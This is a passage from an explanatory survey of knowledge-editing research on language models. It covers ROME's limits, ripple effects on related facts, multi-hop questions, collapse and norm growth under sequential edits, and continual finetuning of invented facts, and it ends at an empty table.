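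ROME did better on simpler material. In the realistic test, its edits to Llama 3 8B succeeded for 82.0% of zsRE questions and 87.7% of CounterFact prompts. The early results overstated how well editing works, but ROME can usually make a model give a short new answer to the question used for the edit.

### Editing where the fact is not stored

ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing finds where a model stores facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and editing works best there, edits should be more successful at layers with large tracing effects.

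They found no such relationship. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, but editing those layers still worked.

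ROME alone may be a weak test of tracing because its scores left little variation to explain. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the effect of layer may mostly reflect the difference between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of finetuning, and tried erasing or strengthening facts as well as replacing them. Across these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing never explained more than another 3.2%, though much of the variation remained.

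A better defence of ROME starts from Meng and colleagues' original hypothesis that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a particular fact wouldn't necessarily identify the best layer for changing it. They compared averages over many facts, and the middle layers did best on average in both tracing and editing. But this doesn't explain why edits also worked so well far outside the middle layers.

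Hase and colleagues suggest that each layer adds information to the hidden state, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They still consider tracing useful because it showed that the subject's last token matters, and edits there work better on average. But finding where a model carries a fact is a different problem from finding where to intervene. Tracing may also be too unstable to guide the choice of layer. When Benz and colleagues traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, they got layers 12, 16 and 20, although they tried only a few such examples.

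Later evidence supports the idea that edits override facts without replacing them. Benz and colleagues examined what GPT-2 XL would predict if it had to answer at each layer. For Elon Musk's birthplace, "South" (from "South Africa") became the top prediction at layer 42. After a ROME edit changed the answer to "Germany", the new answer was already the top prediction at layer 24. This is only one example, but it suggests that the model processes the inserted fact differently from one learned in pretraining.

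In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for the original facts in edited models. They used thousands of edits to train a single mask that sets some of an edited layer's weights to zero, then applied it to edits it had not been trained on. In three models, the mask removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the layer's weights and made the original answer more probable than the new one again for 68% to 82% of ROME and MEMIT edits. The test covered the same ten types of fact as the training, so the mask might work less well on other types.

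A mask trained on other edits cannot supply the original answer to a new question, so most of that information must still have been in the model. Holmov and colleagues argue that an edit writes an unusually strong signal, which draws later layers' attention away from the original fact. When they applied the mask before editing, the edit success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that edits depend on this mechanism. They think the mechanism also explains why edits often fail to change related facts.

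## What an edited fact fails to change

On the project page for ROME, Meng and colleagues show an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and write that the model applies the new fact "in very different linguistic contexts". The edited model produces convincing details, such as that the tower is right across from St Peter's Basilica. However, Thibodeau found in *But is it really in Rome?* (2022) that such edits often don't work in reverse and may not carry over to synonyms. The failure in reverse is unsurprising, since models often can't reverse facts learned in ordinary training either.

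If the tower stood in Rome, it would also be in Italy, and so would the restaurants inside it. Its height and year of completion would stay the same, and the Louvre would still be in Paris. Ripple effects are the other facts that must change to stay consistent with an edited fact. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, proposed six tests of whether the right facts change and the others don't. The table applies all but the last to the tower, because the last needs a relation with several correct answers.

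| Test | Question after the edit | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy |
| Composition with a fact about the new answer | Which river flows through the city where the Eiffel Tower stands? | The Tiber |
| Composition with a fact about another subject | In which city is the building that houses the restaurant Le Jules Verne? | Rome |
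| Aliases | Where is La Tour Eiffel? | Rome |
| Relation specificity | In which year did the Eiffel Tower open? | 1889 |
| Preservation | Who is a sibling of the musician Prince, apart from the one just added? | Tyka Nelson |

It is not always clear what else should change when a fact is edited. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is hard to say whether the 1889 World's Fair was held there too. This is part of a wider problem about how to revise beliefs. Cohen and colleagues considered only facts within two steps of the edited fact's subject or answer, where simple rules usually determine what should change.

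### Tests of ripple effects

Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on 54 relations in Wikidata. It contains 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 facts about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. For the random and popular subjects, they made each edit false by replacing the true answer with another of the same type, such as London as the capital of France. They scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked for the fact directly, and used only questions whose original answers the model had known.

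Even with these allowances, editing methods averaged between 38% and 66%. Some tests are also much easier than others, which inflates the averages. MEMIT averaged 49.6% on popular subjects in GPT-2 XL. It scored 100% on aliases and on preservation, but between 6.7% (logical generalization) and 45.2% on the other four tests.

Edits often changed facts that should have stayed the same. Across the three sets of facts, ROME scored only 37.6% on relation specificity in GPT-2 XL. ROME's design makes this damage likely. A model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if a prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower", the activations at "Tower" are the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about location or height. ROME therefore inserts the same signal for "Rome" in both cases, and later layers must filter it out when the question is about height. Damage can also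 reach other subjects. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted changes follow correlations in the model's internal representations, which need not match the connections people see between facts.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked much better. Cohen and colleagues wrote "Imagine that" followed by the new fact before each question and left the weights unchanged. This beat ROME by 29 percentage points in LLaMA 7B and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights. The models could therefore work out many consequences of the new fact that they missed when it was edited into their weights.

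Comparisons between editing methods on this benchmark need some care because the ripple scores cover only the edits that took hold. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) ran 100 of its edits under each of several conditions, and between 18 and 99 took hold. Two methods with the same score may therefore have been tested on quite different questions.

### Questions that need several facts

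*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests composition with longer chains of facts. One question is in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. The edits make James Watt the creator and move his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing, so the new answer is Beijing.

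The benchmark has 9,218 chains of two to four facts with invented changes, and another 1,868 with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023. Zhong and colleagues kept only chains whose unedited facts GPT-J could recall one at a time. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly. The table shows GPT-J's results on 3,000 of the chains with invented changes, with the edits for each chain made separately.

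| Method | Edits recalled | All single facts in the chain recalled | Full question correct | Full question correct, with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Finetuning one layer | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

GPT-J was already bad at combining facts before editing. It could recall every fact in these chains but answered only 40.5% of the questions. That weakness explains little of the drop after editing. Given its recall of the single facts, the ROME-edited model would have scored about 34% if it had combined them as well as the original did. Writing out the steps raised the edited model's score, but only to half the unedited model's score.

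These are old and fairly small models. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including some that reason at length before answering. They wrote 500 questions each on programming, mathematics and recent facts from Wikidata. One Wikidata question asks where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. They asked each model ten times about the facts needed to answer the questions to find out which ones it lacked, then supplied the missing facts in the prompt, by finetuning or through an external memory. They didn't test ROME or MEMIT.

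Their strictest score counts an answer only if it is correct and the reasoning contains every required fact. The table shows this score on the Wikidata questions. (Feng and colleagues treat o4-mini as the long-reasoning counterpart of GPT-4.1-mini.)

| Model | No new facts | Facts in the prompt | Facts in the prompt, longer reasoning | Finetuned on the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | – | 12.7% |
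| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5% | 83.6% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 73.6% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini / o4-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | 79.6% | – |

New facts in the prompt helped the Qwen and GPT models greatly on these questions but did almost nothing for Llama. In programming and mathematics, the gains were small for most models, and some scores fell. Models could use the facts and still fail to solve a programming task. o4-mini's reasoning contained all the required facts for 77.0% of the tasks, but the model met the strict standard on only 40.6%.

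Finetuning barely changed any of the Wikidata scores. This is limited evidence that the models failed to compose the facts, because they may not have learned the facts well enough to recall them.

Feng and colleagues report that longer reasoning lowered the Qwen models' performance, but part of the drop comes from the strict score. On the mathematics questions, longer reasoning raised the smallest Qwen model's share of correct answers from 57.6% to 75.6%, while its strict score fell from 49.2% to 7.1% because it solved more problems without stating each expected step. On the Wikidata questions, longer reasoning made the same model worse on both measures, but the 8-billion-weight model gave slightly more correct answers.

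When the prompt contained the missing facts for all 500 questions at once, that larger Qwen model's strict score with longer reasoning fell from 73.6% to 11.2%. The score for o4-mini hardly changed.

### Why the consequences don't follow

One possible cause is that an edit depends too much on how the prompt refers to the subject. ROME changes the output for one key, and referring to the subject another way may produce a different key. But other names for the subject are a minor problem. In every setting Cohen and colleagues tested, the edited models gave the new answer to at least 86.8% of questions that used an alias, which counts against Thibodeau's more pessimistic finding about synonyms.

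The words around a subject affect its key more in later layers. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-J's keys for the same subject in original and reworded prompts. Their average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25, and edits succeeded less often on reworded prompts as the similarity fell. This is a correlation, since He and colleagues didn't test whether correcting the keys would make the edits work.

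A second possible cause is that the model stores related facts separately. The training data contain many sentences that place the Eiffel Tower in France without mentioning Paris, so a model may have learned the country directly instead of inferring it from the city. None of these studies tested this directly, but Cohen and colleagues' results offer some indirect support. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalization for random subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones, which the training data cover much more fully.

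If a separate, unedited trace supplied the answer, though, the model should give the old one. Cohen and colleagues read 200 failures of ROME in each of three models and found the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. The rest were new wrong answers or replies like "unknown". The benchmark also includes facts that should have stayed the same, so the share of old answers is probably higher among questions whose answers should have changed. Still, many failures look more like confusion than like an old fact that survived.

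The best-tested explanation is that the model may not need the edited fact until after it has passed the edited layer. Suppose an edit changes the Burj Khalifa's location to Spain, and the question is "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?" The model first has to work out that the building is the Burj Khalifa. If that takes ten layers and the edit is in layer 5, the edit has no effect because layer 5 has already run.

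He and colleagues tested this by placing ROME edits at different depths in GPT-J. Some edits changed the first fact needed to answer a question (which building is the tallest), and others changed the second (where that building is). The prompts encouraged the model to answer without writing out its steps.

| Edited layers | First fact edited: reworded question | First fact edited: two-step question | Second fact edited: reworded question | Second fact edited: two-step question |
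|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5% | 23.3% | 91.6% | 39.8% |

Edits to the first fact worked best in early layers and edits to the second in late ones, as the explanation predicts. The second pattern is stronger after accounting for the greater fragility of late edits. At layer 5, an edit to the second fact carried over about 5% as often as it succeeded on reworded questions, compared with 36% at layer 20. An editor can't choose the right layer in advance, since the same fact may come first in one question and second in another.

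He and colleagues therefore inserted the fact at six layers at once, which raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. All of that gain came from edits to the second fact, and some of it may not reflect reasoning. When the second fact is edited, its new answer is also the answer to the full question, so a model that outputs "Spain" far too often would score well. The six-layer edits did cause this kind of overuse, and specificity on CounterFact fell from 76.3% with one edited layer to 17.0% with six. For edits to the first fact, where the two answers differ, the extra copies lowered accuracy from 28.3% to 23.3%.

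Those edits to the first fact also show another cause, that the edited answer is too strong. Suppose an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world. Asked which country has the tallest building, the model may reply "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". With the edit at layer 5, GPT-J answered 85 of the 240 questions correctly by this count, but 121 once He and colleagues removed the intermediate answer from its output. Removing it made almost no difference in the unedited model (121 correct answers against 125).

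This experiment tested one method on one 2021 model, so the particular layers mean little for other models. But it does explain why writing out the steps helps. Once the model has written "Burj Khalifa", the name passes through all the layers again, including the edited one.

### Whether the old fact is gone

The mask with which Holmov and colleagues undid most ROME and MEMIT edits suggests a more general explanation, that these methods suppress the old fact and never replace it. They trained the mask on 3,000 edits at once by minimizing

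$$\beta D_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\; r - S_{\max}) + \max\big(0,\; \log P(o_*) - \log P(o_c) + \delta\big)$$

The first term, weighted by $\beta$, measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the unedited model's. The second penalizes the mask if the share of weights it removes, $r$, exceeds a limit $S_{\max}$. The third is zero only when the original answer $o_c$ beats the edited answer $o_*$ by a margin $\delta$.

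For ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the mask also raised the share of the 1,700 test cases in which the top prediction matched the original model's from 1% to 77%. Holmov and colleagues then measured how much each part of the network contributed to the answer. At the edited layer, the feed-forward contribution was 35 times as large for the edited fact as for the original one. In later layers, the feed-forward contributions to the two facts were similar, but attention contributed much more to the edited one until the mask removed this increase.

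He and colleagues found that the original answer was still among GPT-J's ten most probable tokens after 46% of the edits. This is weak support for the same conclusion, because a common country or city might be among the top ten for such a prompt anyway.

The masking result covers only facts from CounterFact and three models with at most 7 billion weights, and it doesn't cover AlphaEdit. The evidence also varies between models. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer rose from 4.5% for the original facts to 87% for the edited ones. In Llama 3.2, both averages were 0.02% or lower, so the comparison is between two words that the model would hardly ever produce. ROME changes only one layer, so the old fact may partly survive because other layers hold copies of it. The mask shows that the fact is still somewhere in the model, but not how much of it the edit destroyed in the layer it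 changed.

Holmov and colleagues didn't test related facts, so it is unclear how far suppression explains why edits fail to spread. The survival of the old fact can't be the whole explanation. Putting the new fact in the prompt also leaves the old one intact in the weights, yet the model's answers reflect the new fact's consequences far more often. How an edit inserts the new fact, at one place in the network and with excessive strength, seems at least as important.

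Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that facts developers try to remove this way can often still be recovered, and Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) summarizes this finding.

### Edits that the model's reasoning rejects

An old fact that survives an edit may matter more in a model that reasons in writing, because each step is another chance for the fact to come up. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found cases where a model's written reasoning explicitly rejects an edit. They tested only models that take both images and text, so the evidence contradicting the edit usually came from a picture. In one example, the picture shows the Central Library of UNAM, the national university of Mexico, but the edit identifies it as Brasenose College, Oxford. In its reasoning, the model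 correctly identifies the library, mentions the conflicting claim, and dismisses it.

Standard scoring misses this because under teacher forcing the model never writes its reasoning. Huang and colleagues instead had another language model read the full output. They counted an edit as successful only if the answer was right and the reasoning relied on the edited fact. They also separated cases where the picture was compatible with the edit from cases where it clearly contradicted the edit, as when a film poster showed the original title.

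The pattern is clearest when the edit is in the prompt, since this leaves the weights unchanged. Vision-R1, a reasoning model, accepted 57.2% of such edits when the picture was compatible with them and 10.8% when it wasn't. LLaVA-1.5, an older model that doesn't write out its reasoning, accepted 99.7% and 92.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that the resistance is specific to models that can reason against an edit. But Qwen2.5-VL, which they describe as having no such built-in reasoning, accepted even fewer than Vision-R1, at 23.7% and 6.1%. Newer training in general may therefore explain the difference equally well.

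Changing Vision-R1's weights with finetuning, LoRA or WISE stopped it from ever producing its normal format of reasoning followed by an answer. LoRA edits still succeeded in 73.4% of compatible cases and 43.2% of contradictory ones, but the broken format makes it hard to tell whether the failures were rejections of the edit or damage to the model. Huang and colleagues didn't test ROME or MEMIT.

The paper's method, also called CRANE, looks up the edited fact when a question needs it and trains the model to follow that fact even when the picture contradicts it. It succeeded in 96.9% of such cases. Whether following the edited fact is an improvement depends on the edit. In the library example, the model was right to reject it.

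## What happens as more facts are written in

Keeping a model up to date takes thousands of changes, and each edit alters a matrix that earlier edits have already altered. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) describes the edited matrix as the original plus a sum of updates,

$$W_N = W + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\Delta W_j$$

and argues that this sum gradually breaks the match between the keys and values of facts that nobody meant to edit.

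The side effects of edits add up faster when they point the same way. Suppose each edit shifts the output for an unrelated key by 0.5% of its length. If the shifts have random directions, they partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of the number of edits, reaching 5% after 100 edits and 50% after 10,000. If they all point the same way, the total reaches 50% after 100 edits and 50 times the length of the original output after 10,000.

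### Collapse after one edit

Some edits ruin a model without any accumulation. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) used ROME to make each CounterFact edit to a fresh copy of GPT-J. Some of the copies had an extremely high perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and one that the study examined more closely generated only meaningless text. (A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones.)

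Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, traced the cause to a mismatch in ROME's released code. ROME's formula divides each update by $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*$, where $k_*$ is the subject's key averaged over several preceding texts. The code instead used

$$(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_u$$

where $k_u$ is the key for the subject with no added text before it. With the same key in both places, this number is always positive. With two different keys, it can come close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update enormous. In GPT-2 XL, it averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse and 9.60 for normal ones. The worst collapse raised perplexity from 69 to about 26,000.

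The two keys differ most when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, because the first token has unusual activations in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Llama 3 and Mistral avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special marker before the text. Without the marker, they collapse too. Benz and colleagues' edit to "China", a single token at the start of the prompt, raised perplexity 50-fold. Their edits to "Sri Lanka", which opened the prompt but has more than one token, and to "Germany", which was in the middle of a prompt, did no harm.

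The fix is to use the averaged key throughout. This kept GPT-2 XL's perplexity at 71 or below, but only 5% of the formerly harmful edits worked, because the test prompts still began with the bare subject. When Yang and colleagues put random text before those prompts, all of the edits worked, though only 17% carried over to reworded prompts. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) independently found the same mismatch and corrected it similarly.

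### Gradual loss, then sudden loss

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact after another, using four random sets of 1,000 facts. Almost every ROME edit succeeded at first, but the models slowly forgot earlier edits, got worse at ordinary language tasks and gave more wrong answers about related subjects.

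Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit disabled the model. It lost nearly all the previous edits, new edits began to fail, and it could no longer do any of the language tasks. Such disabling edits moved the layer about 400 times as far from its original weights as normal edits did.

*Rebuilding ROME* attributes the disabling edits to the key mismatch, so a programming error at least partly caused the sudden loss. The gradual loss needs another explanation, because it began well before any disabling edit.

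### Edited layers that outweigh the rest

One measurable sign of the gradual damage is growth in the norm of the edited matrices. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested four editing methods on GPT-2 XL. With all four, the norm of the edited matrices kept rising while the norms of other layers stayed constant. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. The norms of the edited matrices doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT.

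Larger matrices matter because of how a transformer combines its layers. The final hidden state is a sum,

$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} a^i + \sum_{i=1}^{L} m^i$$

where $h^0$ is the input vector and $a^i$ and $m^i$ are the attention and feed-forward outputs of layer $i$. If a few of these vectors become much longer, they dominate the sum, and what the other layers contribute counts for less. In the unedited model, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up 1% of the total length of these vectors. After 10,000 edits, its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and MEMIT's five edited layers together made up 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking": the edits succeed partly by making the edited layers override the rest of the network. That fits Holmov and colleagues' finding that an edit writes an unusually strong signal.

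The edits are also stronger than they need to be. Unedited Llama 3 gave the facts it knew an average probability of 0.49, while edited facts averaged 0.75 with AlphaEdit and 0.99 with a batch version of ROME. Gupta and colleagues propose ENCORE, which stops optimizing the new value as soon as the new answer is the most probable token in every context. It also penalizes moving the matrix away from its original weights. After 10,000 edits with ENCORE, Llama 3 did about as well on six language tasks as before editing. Efficacy was 88.8%, compared with 49.7% for MEMIT, about what guessing would give.

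Since limiting the norm with a penalty reduced the damage, norm growth is probably a cause of it. But the same penalty helped much less when added to AlphaEdit or batch ROME, so other causes must matter too.

### Small changes in weak directions

A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Ren and colleagues argue that this lets even a small, bounded update cause serious distortion. For example, if activations typically vary by 10 units in one direction and 0.01 in another, an edit that shifts both by 0.02 moves the first by 0.2% of its typical variation and the second by 200%.

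To measure this, they collect the centred hidden states for $n$ inputs in a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_k$, which show how much the states vary along each principal direction. The typical size of the variation along direction $k$ is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit shifts a hidden state by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

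A value above 1 means the shift is larger than the normal variation. In the worst case, where every edit pushes in the same direction, $T$ edits multiply the relative change by $T$.

The argument assumes that some directions have very little variation, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the principal directions stay nearly fixed during editing. Measurements support the first assumption. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was 128 million times the smallest. A ratio that large is near the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, so the weakest directions may be partly rounding error. The third assumption holds only briefly, because the weak directions drifted quickly as edits accumulated. Ren and colleagues expect this drift to make the damage worse, but it also means that the linear growth can't be used to forecast what happens over long sequences of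 edits.

It is also uncertain how much the distortion matters. A direction in which activations barely vary may carry nothing the model needs, and Ren and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They compared the median $R_k$ with performance at successive points in a sequence of edits. More distortion went with fewer successful edits for MEMIT (a rank correlation of −0.96) and ROME (−0.86), but AlphaEdit showed no clear relationship (−0.20). Distortion and damage should both grow with the number of edits, so they could be correlated even if neither caused the other. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis to test.

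Their experiments are better evidence that the damage is real. They let edited models write their own answers and had another language model judge the answers. After they edited the whole zsRE test set into Llama 3.1 8B, one question at a time, ROME scored close to zero on every measure. AlphaEdit still produced the new answer for 69% of the edited questions and 56% of reworded ones, but scored only 8% on unrelated questions and 9% on questions that required the model to use the new fact.

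Ten ROME edits to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, lowered its average accuracy on mathematics and other reasoning benchmarks by less than three points, and 100 edits lowered it to almost zero. With AlphaEdit, 100 edits hardly changed its accuracy.

### How far newer methods postpone the damage

AlphaEdit, which keeps updates out of the directions used by a sample of protected facts, was stable for up to 3,000 edits in its original tests. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced the main results and extended the tests to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

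| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

After 5,000 edits, all four models performed at chance. GPT-J's recovery by 10,000 edits is strange, and Suresh and Hariharan can't say whether it is real or a fault in the evaluation. Llama 3 8B's partial recovery is easier to believe, because Gupta and colleagues measured a similar 72.7% after 10,000 edits in their study of norm growth.

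Llama 3 8B also lost abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. After roughly 5,000 edits, it became much worse at distinguishing requests it should refuse from harmless ones that only sound dangerous. Damage may begin even earlier. After 2,000 edits, when efficacy was nearly perfect, the models often generated incoherent text, though a fault in the released code could be partly responsible.

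AlphaEdit failed on Gemma 2, where efficacy was 45% after 2,000 edits. One possible reason is that Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the hidden state, while AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the model adds the output unchanged.

The number of separate updates matters as well as the number of facts. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed on Llama 3 8B after about 2,000 edits, with one fact written in per update. In batches of 100, 5,000 edits take only 50 updates.

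Liu and colleagues explain the differences between methods by how large the edited matrix can become. MEMIT calculates each update without regard to earlier ones, so the norm can grow in proportion to the number of edits $t$. Methods that also protect the keys of earlier edits divide by a matrix that grows with $t$, which limits the size of each update to about $1/t$. The sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows like a logarithm, so

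$$\lVert W_t\rVert_F \le \lVert W_0\rVert_F + \frac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}\,(1+\log t)$$

Here $C_k$ is the greatest length of a key, $C_r$ is the greatest distance between a new value and the layer's current output, and $\alpha$ is a lower limit on how strongly keys use any direction. After every edit, the paper's method calculates the matrix that a single MEMIT batch of all edits so far would have produced. The factor in brackets then becomes 1, and the limit no longer grows.

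These limits hold only while $C_r$ and $C_k$ stay constant, which they don't in a model close to collapse. With a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits, the norm rose steeply at around 6,000 edits despite the logarithmic limit. The batch-equivalent version lasted longer. In Qwen3 8B, its success rate fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and the model's accuracy on MMLU fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. But after 10,000 edits, only 49% of them carried over to reworded prompts. The method also needs a copy of the original weights, and it matches batch editing exactly only if changes to one layer don't alter the targets for the next.

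Other new methods also postpone collapse. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) presents a method that protects the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, tested on up to 20,000 edits to Llama 3. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that its method, StableEdit, and two related ones largely preserved a model's general abilities over long sequences of edits that caused collapse with other methods.

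### Twenty facts, one at a time

Ordinary finetuning can also write in facts one after another, and how much the model forgets depends heavily on the training text. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 4B twenty invented facts, such as that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a new LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

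One experiment compared two kinds of training text. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with what people normally believe.

The test questions were new to the model. Some asked for the fact itself, and others required the model to apply it or combine it with other knowledge. One asked whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the model to conclude that the cold would melt the container. Lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact.

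Immediately after learning a fact from repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 percentage points lower under strict grading than under lenient grading. When they learned from varied examples, the difference was 3 to 4 points. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve results on the harder questions.

After writing in the twentieth fact, O'Neill and colleagues asked the model about the first nineteen and graded its answers strictly. The model answered 1% of the questions correctly when all the facts had come as repeated statements, and 46% when they had all come as varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

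Direct training on varied examples worked better than distillation, which here means training the model to imitate a copy of itself that has the fact in its prompt. With the same varied prompts, distillation retained 13% when the model trained on answers written by the copy. When the model wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities the copy gave at each word, distillation retained 27% or 31%, depending on the measure of difference between the model and the copy.

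### Why the later facts matter more

Varied examples could help by making each fact more durable, or by making training on later facts less destructive. To separate these effects, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact in either style, then the same ten facts in either style. They did this for 24 first facts, with three training runs each. The table shows how many questions about the first fact the model answered correctly at the end.

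| First fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the first fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). Varied wording makes a new fact easier to use, but whether the model retains an old fact depends on how it learns the later ones.

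After training on repeated statements, the model answered every question about some facts incorrectly, and 69% of those answers contained content from a fact learned later. One possible reason is that repeating one statement teaches a model to give that statement in reply to almost anything, while training on 24 different prompts makes it clearer when the fact is relevant.

The total size of the weight change may be a simpler explanation. Twenty-four steps on one repeated sentence change the weights more in total than 24 steps on varied examples, and larger changes tend to cause more forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues didn't control for size, so they can't rule out this explanation.

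Making the updates more orthogonal didn't help. The researchers added a penalty that pushes each new LoRA addition to use input directions that earlier ones don't. This lowered the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, where 1 means identical directions. Accuracy on questions that required applying or combining earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement. The overlap was already below 1% before the penalty, so there was little to remove. An update can also disturb an old fact without overlapping with the update that taught it, because the old fact's activations may still have some component in the new directions.

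The model kept a trace of facts it could no longer answer questions about. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log-probability of one standard statement of each fact. In the 54 cases where the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and then failed every question about it, a median of 69% of the original gain in log-probability remained.

O'Neill and colleagues didn't try to recover the missing answers, whereas Jang and colleagues did so for capitals by changing a hidden state. Training on later statements might also make any statement in the same style more probable, which would inflate the 69%.

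Even with varied examples, learning twenty facts lowered the model's average accuracy on 100 unrelated questions, mostly about mathematics and general knowledge, from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model could still use most facts it was given directly. When the researchers put each learned fact back in the prompt, it correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required applying or combining it.

### Facts that change over time

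A fact may change again after an update, and the model may still need to store what was true before. ROME can't represent both versions because it makes a subject's key produce one new value. A second edit to the same fact therefore replaces the first.

*RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) compares ways of keeping up with facts that changed between January 2024 and October 2025. One such fact is who the richest person in the world was. Larry Ellison took that position from Elon Musk on September 10, 2025 and lost it the next day. Some questions concern a single date, such as who was the richest person on August 20, 2025. Others ask for everyone who held the position during 2024, or which company's rising share price made Musk lose the lead. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B.

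| Method | Facts before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects and dates | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
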